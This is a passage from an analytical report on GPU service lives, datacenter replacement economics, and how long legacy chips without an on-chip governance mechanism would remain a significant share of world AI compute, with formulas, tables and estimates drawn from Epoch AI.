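|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $5,920 | 8.5 cents |
| Maintenance | $5,000 | 7.1 cents |
| Networking and software | $800 | 1.1 cents |
| Total | $11,720 | 16.7 cents |

Suppose an A100 rents for $1 an hour and is busy 70 percent of the time. It then brings in an average of 70 cents for each hour of the year and costs 17 cents to run. The rent could fall to 24 cents before the owner would do better to switch the chip off. Staff and sales costs would raise that threshold somewhat, but it would still be well below $1.

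The argument for a much shorter life uses a different test. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports an analysis by Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates, who counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running cost, its depreciation and the cost of the capital tied up in it. By this standard, AI hardware lasts about three years. Brightman calculates that an H100 makes a profit of $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth.

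That test suits someone deciding whether to buy an H100, but not someone who already owns one. Stojkovic and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000. Even spread over six years, that is $5,000 a year in depreciation, which is more than Brightman's entire $4,400 loss. If that loss includes such a charge, as the definition implies, the chip still brings in more in its fourth year than it costs to run, and a sensible owner with no better use for its power would keep it on.

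### What rents did

Brightman's numbers also give a rough idea of how far rents fell. A profit of $36,000 in a year is $4.11 an hour, so the H100 must have earned more than that in its second year. Two years later, its rent no longer covered its full costs.

Rents for both A100s and H100s then rose in 2026, when the oldest H100s were in their fourth year. An extra 50 cents an hour on a chip rented all year is worth $4,380, almost exactly enough to cancel Brightman's fourth-year loss. Owners who had expected rents to keep falling now have a reason to postpone retiring their chips. AWS said in February that it had never retired an A100 server, which is consistent with this, though it may have had other reasons to keep them.

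The 2026 rise is weaker evidence about later years. Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. If chipmakers catch up with demand, the same A100s could quickly lose their customers. But rents would have to fall far to reach 24 cents. Until then, the owner's strongest reason to remove a working chip is that better hardware could use its electricity.

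### The same megawatt, old chips or new

Many datacenter owners can buy more chips than they can power. A new grid connection may take years, so an owner with a full site has to remove old servers to make room for new ones. Each generation does more work with the same electricity, and Brightman gives this as the main reason that AI hardware becomes obsolete early.

How much more work a newer chip does per watt depends on the workload. Stojkovic and colleagues ran several sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model on different Nvidia GPUs and measured how many requests each GPU could answer per watt without making users wait too long. The A100 answered about a third as many requests per watt as the newer H100 when running the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 18 percent fewer when running the 1-billion-parameter model.

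One megawatt can power 153 A100 servers or 98 H100 servers, since each H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts. The table below uses the same assumptions as the A100 example, and also assumes that customers pay the same for a given amount of work on either chip. A new H100 server costs $375,000, according to the study.

| One megawatt of servers | Keep A100s | H100s, 1-billion model | H100s, 70-billion model |
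|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,224 | 784 | 784 |
| Income per year | $7.5 million | $9.2 million | $22.5 million |
| Running cost per year | $1.8 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Income less running cost | $5.7 million | $7.7 million | $21.0 million |
| Price of the new servers | – | $36.8 million | $36.8 million |
| Years for the extra income to repay the price | – | 19 | 2.4 |

An owner should replace the A100s if it serves large models, even though the chips still earn $5.7 million a year, and keep them if it serves small ones.

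The 2.4-year payback period is optimistic because it requires each H100 to earn about $4.70 per hour of customer use, nearly five times as much as an A100. An owner who rents out chips by the hour for less than that will wait longer for the replacement to pay off. To recover the cost of the new servers within five years, the owner would have to charge about $3 an hour for each H100.

The result also depends on the site having no spare power. If the owner could get a second megawatt, the electrical and cooling equipment for it would cost about $9.5 million at the study's prices. The owner could then install the new H100s there and keep running the A100s. The A100s' earnings would cover the extra cost in under two years. So a company with spare power adds new chips instead of replacing old ones.

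Brightman goes further and argues that most of the hyperscalers' spending replaces old capacity, with only about a third going to expansion. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that the cumulative computing power sold tripled during 2025. Replacing every chip sold before that year would have taken only half of the computing power sold during it, and owners plainly did not replace every chip. Power shortages may well determine whether new chips replace old ones at a particular site, but they cannot have made replacement the main use of new chips in 2025.

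### Microsoft's search for the best schedule

Stojkovic and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Azure, also looked for the cheapest replacement schedule for the years 2015 to 2030. They simulated a fleet that answers 100,000 requests a second at the start, with demand growing by 15 percent a year and models getting steadily larger. Each GPU generation could stay in service for one to ten years, or the owner could skip it. They tested the schedules in 10,000 simulated futures with different chip prices, electricity prices and rates of improvement.

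The traditional five-year cycle was close to the best for ordinary servers, but many other schedules were 15 to 20 percent cheaper for AI servers. Keeping GPUs for more than six years remained cost-effective for most generations before Nvidia's B100, except where the next chip was much better. For example, replacing V100s with A100s early saved money. The cheapest schedule skipped the Blackwell-generation B100 and B200 and kept the H100 and its successor, the H200, for longer.

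The best service life depended on the pace of technology. When the researchers optimised buildings, replacements and software together, it was three years if both hardware and models improved exponentially, five if both improved at a steady rate, and eight if both slowed down.

Old chips did better than their specifications suggest, which supports Nadella's point about software. Writing an answer uses less of a GPU's arithmetic capacity than reading the question, so an owner can use new chips for reading and old ones for writing. Some newer model designs also suit old hardware. A V100 ran a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 7.7 times slower than an H200, but was only 3.6 times slower on Mamba, a similarly sized model that keeps track of text differently.

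The simulation uses public prices rather than Microsoft's own records, and it covers only inference. It also minimises the cost of meeting a fixed demand. A company that could sell more computing than it has power to run is closer to the megawatt example, and would replace its chips sooner. The study is most useful as evidence that no single replacement cycle suits every fleet, but it cannot show that Microsoft or any other company follows the cheapest one.

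### What lengthens and shortens the cycle

Owners replace chips sooner when a site is full and has no prospect of more power, especially if they serve large models. A sudden improvement in chips also leads to earlier replacement. Stojkovic and colleagues simulated a threefold jump in performance and found that owners should replace even fairly new equipment straight away and accept the accounting loss. A sharp fall in chip prices also brings purchases forward. So do larger models, because they need more memory and some will not fit on older GPUs.

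Owners keep chips longer when new ones are expensive, scarce or only slightly better. They also do so when they have spare power, cheap electricity or plenty of undemanding work. In another of the simulated futures, demand tripled suddenly and then stopped growing, and the cheapest response was to stop expanding and keep the existing chips longer. This matters for a late start date because a slump in purchases would stop new chips from diluting the old ones and also give owners a reason to keep the old ones.

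Environmental targets could shorten or lengthen the time GPUs stay in service. *EcoServe* (2025) calculates that replacing GPUs every three years while keeping the rest of the server for nine produces less carbon than replacing everything every four. In that model, making a GPU emits relatively little carbon, so the electricity saved by a more efficient one soon makes up for it. *CarbonSim* (2026), which simulates hardware upgrades more generally, finds that keeping old equipment can be better where the load is light or the grid is clean.

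A chip that a company replaces to free up power can stay in service elsewhere. The A100s in the megawatt example still work, and anyone with spare electricity who could earn more than 24 cents an hour from them would have reason to run them. A power shortage at the largest datacenters could therefore move chips to smaller datacenters without reducing the installed stock.

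## Calculating what share of compute would lack the mechanism

The uncovered share depends mainly on the chips' service life and the growth factor *g*, the multiple by which newly shipped computing power grows each year. Service life is probably about six years and plausibly between four and nine. At the present *g* of about 2.5, legacy chips would make up 40 percent of the world's AI computing power one year after the start date, and 6 percent after three. If *g* were 1.3, they would still make up 31 percent after three years.

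### Six years of shipments

Suppose chipmakers ship 100 units of computing power this year, shipments have grown 2.5-fold every year, and each chip serves for exactly six years. Shipments in the previous five years were then 40, 16, 6.4, 2.6 and 1 units, starting with last year. Owners have retired everything older, so the installed stock is 166 units. If only the two newest batches have the mechanism, the four older ones lack it. Those four total 26 units, or 16 percent of the stock.

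The general formula is easiest to derive by first imagining that chips last forever. A stock that grows by a factor of *g* each year was *g*^−*t* of its present size *t* years ago. If the mechanism arrived then, that older stock is the legacy share. Retirement removes every chip older than the service life, *L*. By the same reasoning, those chips would have made up *g*^−*L* of the everlasting stock. Subtracting them from both the legacy chips and the total gives:

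legacy share = (*g*^−*t* − *g*^−*L*) ÷ (1 − *g*^−*L*)

Once *t* reaches *L*, the last legacy chip has retired and the share is zero. If shipments stay the same each year, the share is (*L* − *t*) ÷ *L*.

The table applies the formula to three growth factors and three service lives. Its percentages are calculations, not published estimates. Three years is shorter than even the low estimate of service life, but pessimists about chip lifetimes use it. The last column shows how long the legacy share takes to fall to 10 percent.

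| Growth factor | Service life | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Years to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 years | 36% | 10% | 0% | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 6 years | 40% | 16% | 6% | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 9 years | 40% | 16% | 6% | 2.5 |
| 1.3 | 3 years | 58% | 25% | 0% | 2.6 |
| 1.3 | 6 years | 71% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| 1.3 | 9 years | 75% | 55% | 40% | 6.4 |
| 1 (no growth) | 3 years | 67% | 33% | 0% | 2.7 |
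| 1 (no growth) | 6 years | 83% | 67% | 50% | 5.4 |
| 1 (no growth) | 9 years | 89% | 78% | 67% | 8.1 |

When shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, extending service life from six years to nine barely changes the share of compute that lacks the mechanism, because chips more than six years old would be only 0.4 percent of the stock even if owners never retired any. If shipments grew 1.3-fold a year, chips that old would be 21 percent of the stock under the same assumption. With no growth, extending service life from three years to nine raises the share of compute without the mechanism in year 2 from 33 to 78 percent.

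Whether chips last three years or nine therefore matters most to someone who expects the AI boom to end. Anyone who expects it to continue can use a rough service life and focus on estimating growth.

Real chips do not all retire at the same age. If retirement ages varied around six years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, legacy chips would still make up 50 percent of the stock in year 3 with no growth. In year 6, when the formula gives zero, they would make up about 10 percent. With 2.5-fold growth, the year 6 share would be well under 1 percent.

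### Which growth factor to use

Epoch AI has published three growth rates that could serve as *g*, and they measure different things.

| Published | What grew | Period | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Computing power of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs in service, 16-bit | Since 2019 | 2.3 |
| January 2026 | Computing power sold each quarter by the major chipmakers, 8-bit | Since 2022 | 3.3 |
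| October 2026 | Computing power sold each quarter by the major chipmakers, 8-bit | Since 2024 | 2.5 |

For the first, Epoch AI divided Nvidia's datacenter revenue among chip models in the proportions found in a database of known AI clusters. Those clusters account for only about a fifth of the spending, so the method depends on the rest having a similar mix. The researchers then removed chips as they reached an assumed age of failure. The result is the growth in the stock of chips still in service, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.2 to 2.5. It excludes Google's TPUs and all other chips that compete with Nvidia's.

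The January 2026 figure is higher partly because it covers the surge of 2023, when H100 sales rose sharply. Epoch AI describes the figure as growth in total available capacity, but the trend line is fitted to quarterly sales and doesn't account for retirements. Its interval is also wide, from 2.7 to 4.1. The October figure starts after the 2023 surge, so it is the best of the three for estimating future growth.

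If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate. After a surge, the stock can grow faster than sales for a while. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, sales of computing power grew 2.7-fold while the cumulative total tripled. Computing power sold before 2025 therefore made up a third of the total at the end of that year, compared with the 40 percent that the formula gives for year 1. This means the formula slightly overstates the share of compute that would lack a mechanism introduced during a surge.

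It is unclear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Another way to judge a future *g* is to split it into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. Its quarterly figures add up to inflation-adjusted chip spending of about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a rise of 63 percent. Multiplying 1.63 by 1.49 gives 2.4, close to the measured growth factor.

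If spending stopped rising but chips' performance per dollar kept improving at the same rate, *g* would still be about 1.5. With a six-year service life, the legacy share would then be 63 percent after one year, 39 percent after two and 23 percent after three. For *g* to fall to 1, spending would have to shrink by a third every year, or performance per dollar would have to stop improving. But performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. If the start date fell in a slow period, the legacy share would fall more slowly than the average rate suggests.

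The growth factor also depends on the kind of work being measured. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long, multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. If agentic capacity kept growing at that rate, legacy chips would provide 22 percent of it after one year and 5 percent after two. One year of growth is weak evidence for a trend, but it suggests that legacy chips' share of raw computing power can overstate what they contribute to the newest uses.

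### How much the assumed lifetime changes the growth rate

Epoch AI assumed an average lifetime of five years in its main estimate of the stock of computing power from Nvidia's chips. It repeated the calculation with three and nine years, and the stock grew 2.3-fold a year in every case. The total at the end of 2024 changed only modestly, from about 3 × 10^21 operations a second with a three-year lifetime to about 4 × 10^21 with five or nine years.

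The lifetimes of three and nine years came from failure records for Titan and Meta's Llama 3 run. Many of those failures did not destroy the chip, so Epoch AI treats both figures as lower bounds. The nine-year case is therefore more relevant to service life, and its result barely differs from the main estimate.

Epoch AI uses the same arithmetic as the legacy-share formula to check whether second-hand chips could distort its count, since it might count a chip twice if the chip moves to a new datacenter. If owners typically sell after three years, such chips make up at most 1 ÷ 2.3^3, or about a twelfth, of the total.

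### How quickly new chips displaced Volta

Nvidia has replaced its main datacenter chip several times, and each replacement resembles the introduction of chips with a governance mechanism. The Volta generation, which includes the V100, provided almost all of Nvidia's AI computing power until the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, began shipping in volume in late 2020. Volta chips can therefore stand in for legacy chips, which lack the mechanism, with the third quarter of 2020 as the start date.

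The second column below comes from Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's stock. The third comes from the formula, with a growth factor of 2.3 and a six-year service life.

| Quarter | Volta's share of Nvidia's computing power | Legacy share from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2020 | 95% | 100% |
| Q3 2021 | 41% | 43% |
| Q1 2022 | 26% | 28% |
| Q3 2022 | 15% | 18% |
| Q3 2023 | 7% | 8% |
| Q4 2024 | 2% | 2% |

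Volta's share fell to 2 percent mainly because Nvidia's total computing power grew about 37-fold. Retirement contributed little, and most of the Volta chips were still in service when their share reached that level. Their computing power stayed at about 1.1 × 10^20 operations a second throughout 2021 and 2022, then fell by about a quarter in 2023 and levelled off.

The close match is only limited support for the formula. The growth factor of 2.3 comes from the same data, so the formula was bound to get the overall decline about right. The count also starts in the last quarter before Ampere arrived in volume, and one quarter later Volta's share was already down to 74 percent. Epoch AI assumed a lifetime for the chips in its series, so the comparison cannot confirm that they last six years. It does show that a single constant growth factor can describe several years of uneven sales reasonably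 well.

### Old designs keep selling

The next changeover, to the H100's generation, Hopper, was slower. Hopper had barely entered service at the end of 2022. A year later, older generations still provided 67 percent of Nvidia's computing power, compared with 43 percent under the formula. After two years they provided 23 percent, compared with 18 percent under the formula.

The first-year gap has two causes. More than half of the Hopper computing power in service at the end of 2023 arrived in the final quarter, so it had little time to reduce the older chips' share. Nvidia also kept selling Ampere chips in 2023, raising Ampere's total computing power by about a fifth.

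The move from Hopper to Blackwell shows how gradual such a changeover can be. Based on Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates, Hopper chips made up 59 percent of the new computing power Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024, when the first Blackwell chips appeared. Their share fell to 23 percent in the next quarter, then to 13 percent and 5 percent. If a maker adds a mechanism only to its next design, the effective start date is some months after that design goes on sale. For the two dates to match, the law would have to cover old designs too, or stop their sale.

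Installation causes a similar delay. Chips shipped just before the start date may enter service one or two quarters after it. At 2.5-fold growth, a six-month delay in the effective start date raises the share two years after the intended date from 16 to 25 percent. While the share is still well above zero, each month of delay raises it by about 8 percent in relative terms, for example from 16 percent to a little over 17.

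### Makers who stay out

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that a long transition is tolerable. Legacy chips would leave a significant fraction of the world's computing power ungoverned at first, but that fraction would shrink as new chips spread. Gomes compares this with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals over several years, and concludes that rules need only govern newly added computing power. Today's growth rate supports that conclusion, but only if all newly made accelerators carry the mechanism, a condition Gomes also states.

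Suppose instead that only a fraction *a* of new computing power carries it. The covered part of the stock is then *a* times the part that is not legacy, which gives:

uncovered share = 1 − *a* × (1 − legacy share)

Nvidia sold about 65 percent of the new computing power in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia and Google together sold 87 percent. The next table uses those fractions, with 2.5-fold growth and a six-year service life. The last column shows the uncovered share after all legacy chips have been retired.

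| New computing power with the mechanism | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 16% | 6% | 0% |
| 95% | 43% | 20% | 11% | 5% |
| 87% (Nvidia and Google) | 48% | 27% | 18% | 13% |
| 65% (Nvidia alone) | 61% | 45% | 39% | 35% |

If Nvidia and Google take part, legacy chips make up a larger share of the stock than new chips from other makers for a little over two years. By year 3, legacy chips make up 6 percent and new chips from other makers make up 12 percent. If Nvidia acts alone, the other makers' new chips overtake the legacy chips after about a year and a half.

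A regulator would reduce the uncovered share in year 3 more by getting more makers to take part than by starting a year earlier. With 87 percent participation, starting a year earlier would reduce that share from 18 to 15 percent. Raising participation to 95 percent instead would reduce it to 11 percent. In year 1, however, starting a year earlier would help more, cutting the share from 48 to 27 percent.

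The real fractions are slightly lower than these, because the sales data cover only the largest makers. Epoch AI says its sales database does not track several accelerators, including Intel's Gaudi, Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA and the chips of Cerebras and Groq.

Participation may also fall over time. Gomes warns that overly demanding rules could push users towards ungoverned alternatives. If participating makers' shipments grew 2.5-fold a year and everyone else's grew 3.5-fold, the participating share of new computing power would fall from 87 to 71 percent in three years. The uncovered share would start to rise again after its initial fall. A mechanism that buyers barely notice is less likely to push them towards alternatives than one that slows their chips or requires a licence.

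### The share depends on whose chips are counted

A worldwide average can hide large differences between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If that pattern continued and the United States required the mechanism only on chips sent abroad, at most 28 percent of new computing power would carry it, so the worldwide share without it could never fall below 72 percent. That would be a poor result for a rule meant to oversee all AI development. It might be acceptable for a rule against smuggling, where the share should be measured against computing power outside the United States.

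The formula works for a single country if each input describes that country. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country under export controls adds computing power at a growth factor of 1.5 and keeps its chips for nine years. Its legacy share after three years would be 28 percent, more than four times the 6 percent for the world as a whole. If half of its new computing power came from local makers without the mechanism, its uncovered share would be 64 percent. A low worldwide share would therefore do little to reassure a regulator concerned mainly with that country.

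### Counting chips instead of computing power

Newer chips are more powerful, so old chips make up a larger share of all chips than of total computing power. Summing Epoch AI's estimates gives about 2.3 million accelerators sold in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.7 million in the same quarter of 2025, a rise of 20 percent, while the computing power sold rose 2.9-fold. At the end of September 2025, chips sold more than a year earlier made up 47 percent of all the chips in the data but only 30 percent of the computing power. Both percentages are somewhat too low because the data for some makers begin only in 2024.

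The same difference can appear within months in a single product line. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent in one quarter of 2026, while their computing power doubled.

The legacy-share formula gives the share of chips that lack the mechanism if *g* is the growth in the number of chips shipped. Suppose that number grows by 50 percent a year, the computing power shipped grows 2.5-fold a year, and chips serve for six years. Two years after the start date, 39 percent of chips in service would lack the mechanism, but they would provide only 16 percent of the computing power.

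The share of computing power better indicates how much AI work could happen outside the mechanism's reach, although what the leftover chips can do also depends on their memory and connections. The number of chips is more useful for estimating the effort of finding, inspecting or buying back old hardware, since an inspector needs about as long to check an old chip as a new one. A government could reasonably report that 84 percent of computing power was covered while its inspectors still had to deal with two in every five chips.

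### What happens if growth stops

Every percentage so far assumes that shipments grew at the same rate before and after the start date. A slump or a treaty could change that rate, and the effect on the percentages would depend on what stopped growing.

The table shows legacy chips' calculated share of computing power under different kinds of slowdown. It assumes that the stock was growing 2.5-fold a year before the slowdown, that chips stay in service for six years, and that every maker takes part.

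| After the start date | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 40% | 16% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Shipments stay at the rate reached on the start date | 52% | 35% | 25% | 19% | 12% |
| Production stops after year 2 | 40% | 16% | 15% | 14% | 10% |
| Production stops after year 1 | 40% | 39% | 38% | 36% | 29% |
| Owners only replace chips that retire | 99% | 98% | 94% | 84% | 60% |
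| Production stops on the start date | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If shipments plateau after years of rapid growth, the effect is fairly mild. Annual shipments are by then large compared with the stock, so another year at the same rate still adds many new chips. The legacy share is 25 percent in year 3, compared with 50 percent in the earlier no-growth case, where shipments had been flat for years and much of the stock was older chips.

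A cap on the stock is far worse, because if owners may install a new chip only when an old one retires, the share of compute without the mechanism barely falls for three years. About 60 percent of the chips in service on the start date are less than a year old and will not retire until years 5 and 6. The stock is this young because of the boom, which would have quickly diluted the legacy chips if it had been allowed to continue.

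If production stops, new chips no longer dilute the legacy share. With a halt one year after the start date, the legacy share is 38 percent in year 3, compared with 6 percent if production had kept growing. After the halt, the share falls only as the oldest chips retire, and it falls little because shipments were much smaller when those chips were made.

A treaty limiting AI computing power might rely on an on-chip mechanism for verification, but a cap on production would prevent that mechanism from spreading. Gomes's argument that it is enough to govern new computing power fails if hardly any is being added. Countries that expect to need such a treaty therefore have a reason to introduce the mechanism well before they agree to a cap. In the table, 40 percent of computing power lacks the mechanism if the halt comes after one year of growth, and 16 percent if it comes after two.

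One advantage of a halt for a late starter is that it also stops makers from adding chips without the mechanism. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a one-year delay multiplies the amount without the mechanism by about 2.5. That amount stays fixed during a halt, and governments can deal with it by other means.

The halt could lengthen service lives, however, because owners keep old chips longer when new ones are scarce. If a halt after year 1 led owners to keep chips for nine years rather than six, legacy chips would provide 39 percent of computing power in year 5 instead of 29 percent.

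## Judging what the uncovered chips could still do

The world's stock of accelerators is so large that an uncovered share of 5 percent could train several models the size of the largest on public record. Whether that is acceptable depends on who holds the chips and what the rule is meant to prevent.

### From a share to a training run

The computation that a group of chips can put into a training run is:

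operations = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

An H100 has a peak rate of about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that a run achieves in practice. At 35 percent utilisation, one million H100s running for 90 days would perform about 2.7 × 10^27 operations.

The largest known training run, which produced xAI's Grok 4 model, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, Epoch AI estimates. A million H100s could do that much computation in 17 days, or five times as much in 90.

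Developers publish little about their newest models, so larger runs have probably taken place. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued from Grok 4, released in July 2025, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 operations, nearly double what the million H100s could do in 90 days.

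Estimates of the present world stock are rough. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 large sites represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million, though this may be too high because some sites were still under construction. Five percent of that total is 2.2 million, while five percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 is one million, the number in the example.

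| H100s | Operations in 90 days | What this corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 10^25 | Level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk |
| 37,000 | 10^26 | Reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order |
| 184,000 | 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 |
| 1 million | 2.7 × 10^27 | 5% of computing power sold by the end of 2025 |
| 2.2 million | 6 × 10^27 | 5% of the estimated stock in July 2026 |

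The stock estimates use the 8-bit measure, while the training calculation uses 16-bit rates. The mismatch makes little difference for chips that run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, like the H100. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the 16-bit rate for chips with no 8-bit mode, so it counts those older chips at about half of what they could add to 16-bit training.

The size of the largest known run also reflects how much of its computing power a company chose to use on one model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs, which would probably have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. He calls that "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needs those chips for its users and experiments. An organisation with no customers could use all its chips for one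 run, so it could match a leading developer's largest model with a much smaller fleet.

A later start leaves more uncovered chips in service. The next table assumes 2.5-fold annual growth from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and ignores the few chips that would retire within two years.

| Start date | Legacy stock | Legacy share two years later | Grok 4-sized runs it could do in 90 days |
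|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 16% | 110 |
| End of 2026 | 50 million | 16% | 270 |
| End of 2027 | 125 million | 16% | 680 |

Each year of delay multiplies the legacy stock by 2.5, but its share of the total two years after the start date stays the same, so a government that reports only the share would not notice that the stock is larger.

### How long a design stays at the frontier

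The legacy stock would be less concerning if old chips soon became useless for advanced AI. Epoch AI has studied this by measuring frontier lifespans, the time from a chip design's release to the last top-ranked model trained on it.

The researchers combined a dataset of notable AI models with one of AI hardware. They counted a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it was published. Leaving out consumer graphics cards, they found 14 chip designs that had been used to train at least one frontier model.

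They considered a design's time at the frontier over once it had gone seven months without a new frontier model, because 95 percent of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same design, for the V100 and later designs, were no longer than that. They excluded the two designs that had not yet gone that long.

| Chip designs | Models counted | Number of designs | Median lifespan | Range |
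|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and newer | Frontier | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 years |
| Older than the V100 | Frontier | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 years |
| All | Frontier | 12 | 2.7 years | 0.6 to 4.5 years |
| V100 and newer | All notable | 9 | 2.1 years | 0.3 to 6.5 years |

Epoch AI emphasises the first row because large-scale industrial training began with the V100. The V100 and later designs trained an average of 9.3 frontier models each, compared with 2.1 for earlier designs. The median for all notable models is lower because it includes less popular designs that developers soon dropped.

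Five designs are a small sample, and the 3.9-year median has biases in both directions. Some models came out weeks or months after their training ended, which makes the lifespans slightly too long. Excluding designs still in use probably makes them too short, since the longest-lived designs are the likeliest to be still in use. Epoch AI also could not always tell which chips a developer had used. It identified them for 64 of 88 frontier models, and found that 15 of the other 24 could not affect the result. (Elsewhere the study gives the number of frontier models as 149, without explaining the difference.)

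Frontier lifespan starts when a design is released, so a chip bought two years later has only about two years left at the frontier. If its service life is six years, it would then do other work for four more.

### Why someone might go back to old chips

Developers stopped using these designs for their largest models because they could get better ones. Someone trying to avoid a rule has a reason to use the older designs anyway, because the better chips carry the mechanism. Gomes cites a prediction by Sastry and colleagues that people who cannot get high-end chips will look for ways to use more low-grade ones.

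Old chips can still train notable models, and at least one design since the V100 was still doing so 6.5 years after its release. Leaked data cited by Transformer suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s in 90 to 100 days. Those A100s have only about as much computing power as 8,000 H100s, but they could train the same model again today.

Huawei has already had to build large datacenters with weaker chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes one in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that uses Huawei's Ascend chips and has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's datacenter in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projected for July 2026, Horinger has about 77,000. At 35 percent utilisation, Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six weeks.

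### What stands in the way

Electricity is probably the biggest obstacle. A million H100s draw 700 megawatts, and a datacenter draws roughly twice as much as its chips, so the site would need about 1.4 gigawatts. Matching that computing power with A100s would take about three million chips and 2.4 gigawatts. Few places have that much power to spare, and a site that did would be hard to hide.

Old chips would also need more and more power to keep up with new ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system of 2030 will perform 2 × 10^22 16-bit operations a second, using two million chips and 9 gigawatts. Matching it would take 20 million H100s and about 28 gigawatts. But repeating Grok 4's training run would need only about 260 megawatts over 90 days, or about 65 megawatts over a year.

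Older chips also have less memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at 8 bits per parameter. Holding it takes 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 32 V100s with 32 gigabytes each, before counting working memory. Training needs several times more memory. Spreading a model over more chips also requires passing more data between them, and older chips have slower connections.

The chips in a training run must exchange results constantly, so developers gather them in one place. In May 2026, the largest datacenter in Epoch AI's records had about 760,000 H100-equivalents, so a site with a million H100s would have been larger than any of them. The need for a single site is weakening, though, because the low-bandwidth training methods that undermined the early proposal for a connection cap would also help someone train with chips at several sites.

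### What makes old chips more useful

Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, and they usually work on legacy chips too. These chips can therefore train increasingly capable models even as they fall behind the frontier. The table shows one million H100s over three years if the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level and the computation needed to train a model as good as Grok 4 halves every year. The halving rate is illustrative, not measured.

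| Years later | What the H100s can do in 90 days, as a multiple of the largest run | Models as good as Grok 4 they could train in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 22 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 44 |

The middle column matters if the danger comes from having the most advanced model, and by that measure the chips soon stop being a threat. The last column matters if the danger comes from any model above some fixed level of ability. If Grok 4 were good enough to help someone make a weapon, for example, it would be no less dangerous after better models came out.

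Running a finished model is much easier than training one. A model that fits on one eight-chip server doesn't need a fast connection to other servers, so the owner can put the servers in different places. A million H100s would fill 125,000 such servers, each able to run its own copy of a model for many users at once.

The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 also fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to a Stanford report cited by Gomes. Hardware costs fell by about 30 percent a year, which explains only a factor of two. The rest must have come from smaller models, better software and lower profit margins, and someone with old chips could use the smaller models and better software too. Demand will probably also keep old chips in use. According to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026), demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than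 the capacity to produce it.

Some dangerous uses need hardly any hardware. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. At the A100 rent of $1 an hour used earlier, $1,000 would rent one chip for six weeks. Removing a downloaded model's safety training takes even less computing power. The UK AI Security Institute, which Gomes cites, found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough. No realistic start date would stop people from getting this little computing power, so preventing such attacks has to depend on other measures.

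### Who holds the chips

Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of computing power has gone to the United States. This method works because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, gives the American share for the first half of 2026 as 78 percent. China had about 18 percent of the world's chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Inspectors there would have nearly twice as many chips to check as China's share of computing power suggests.

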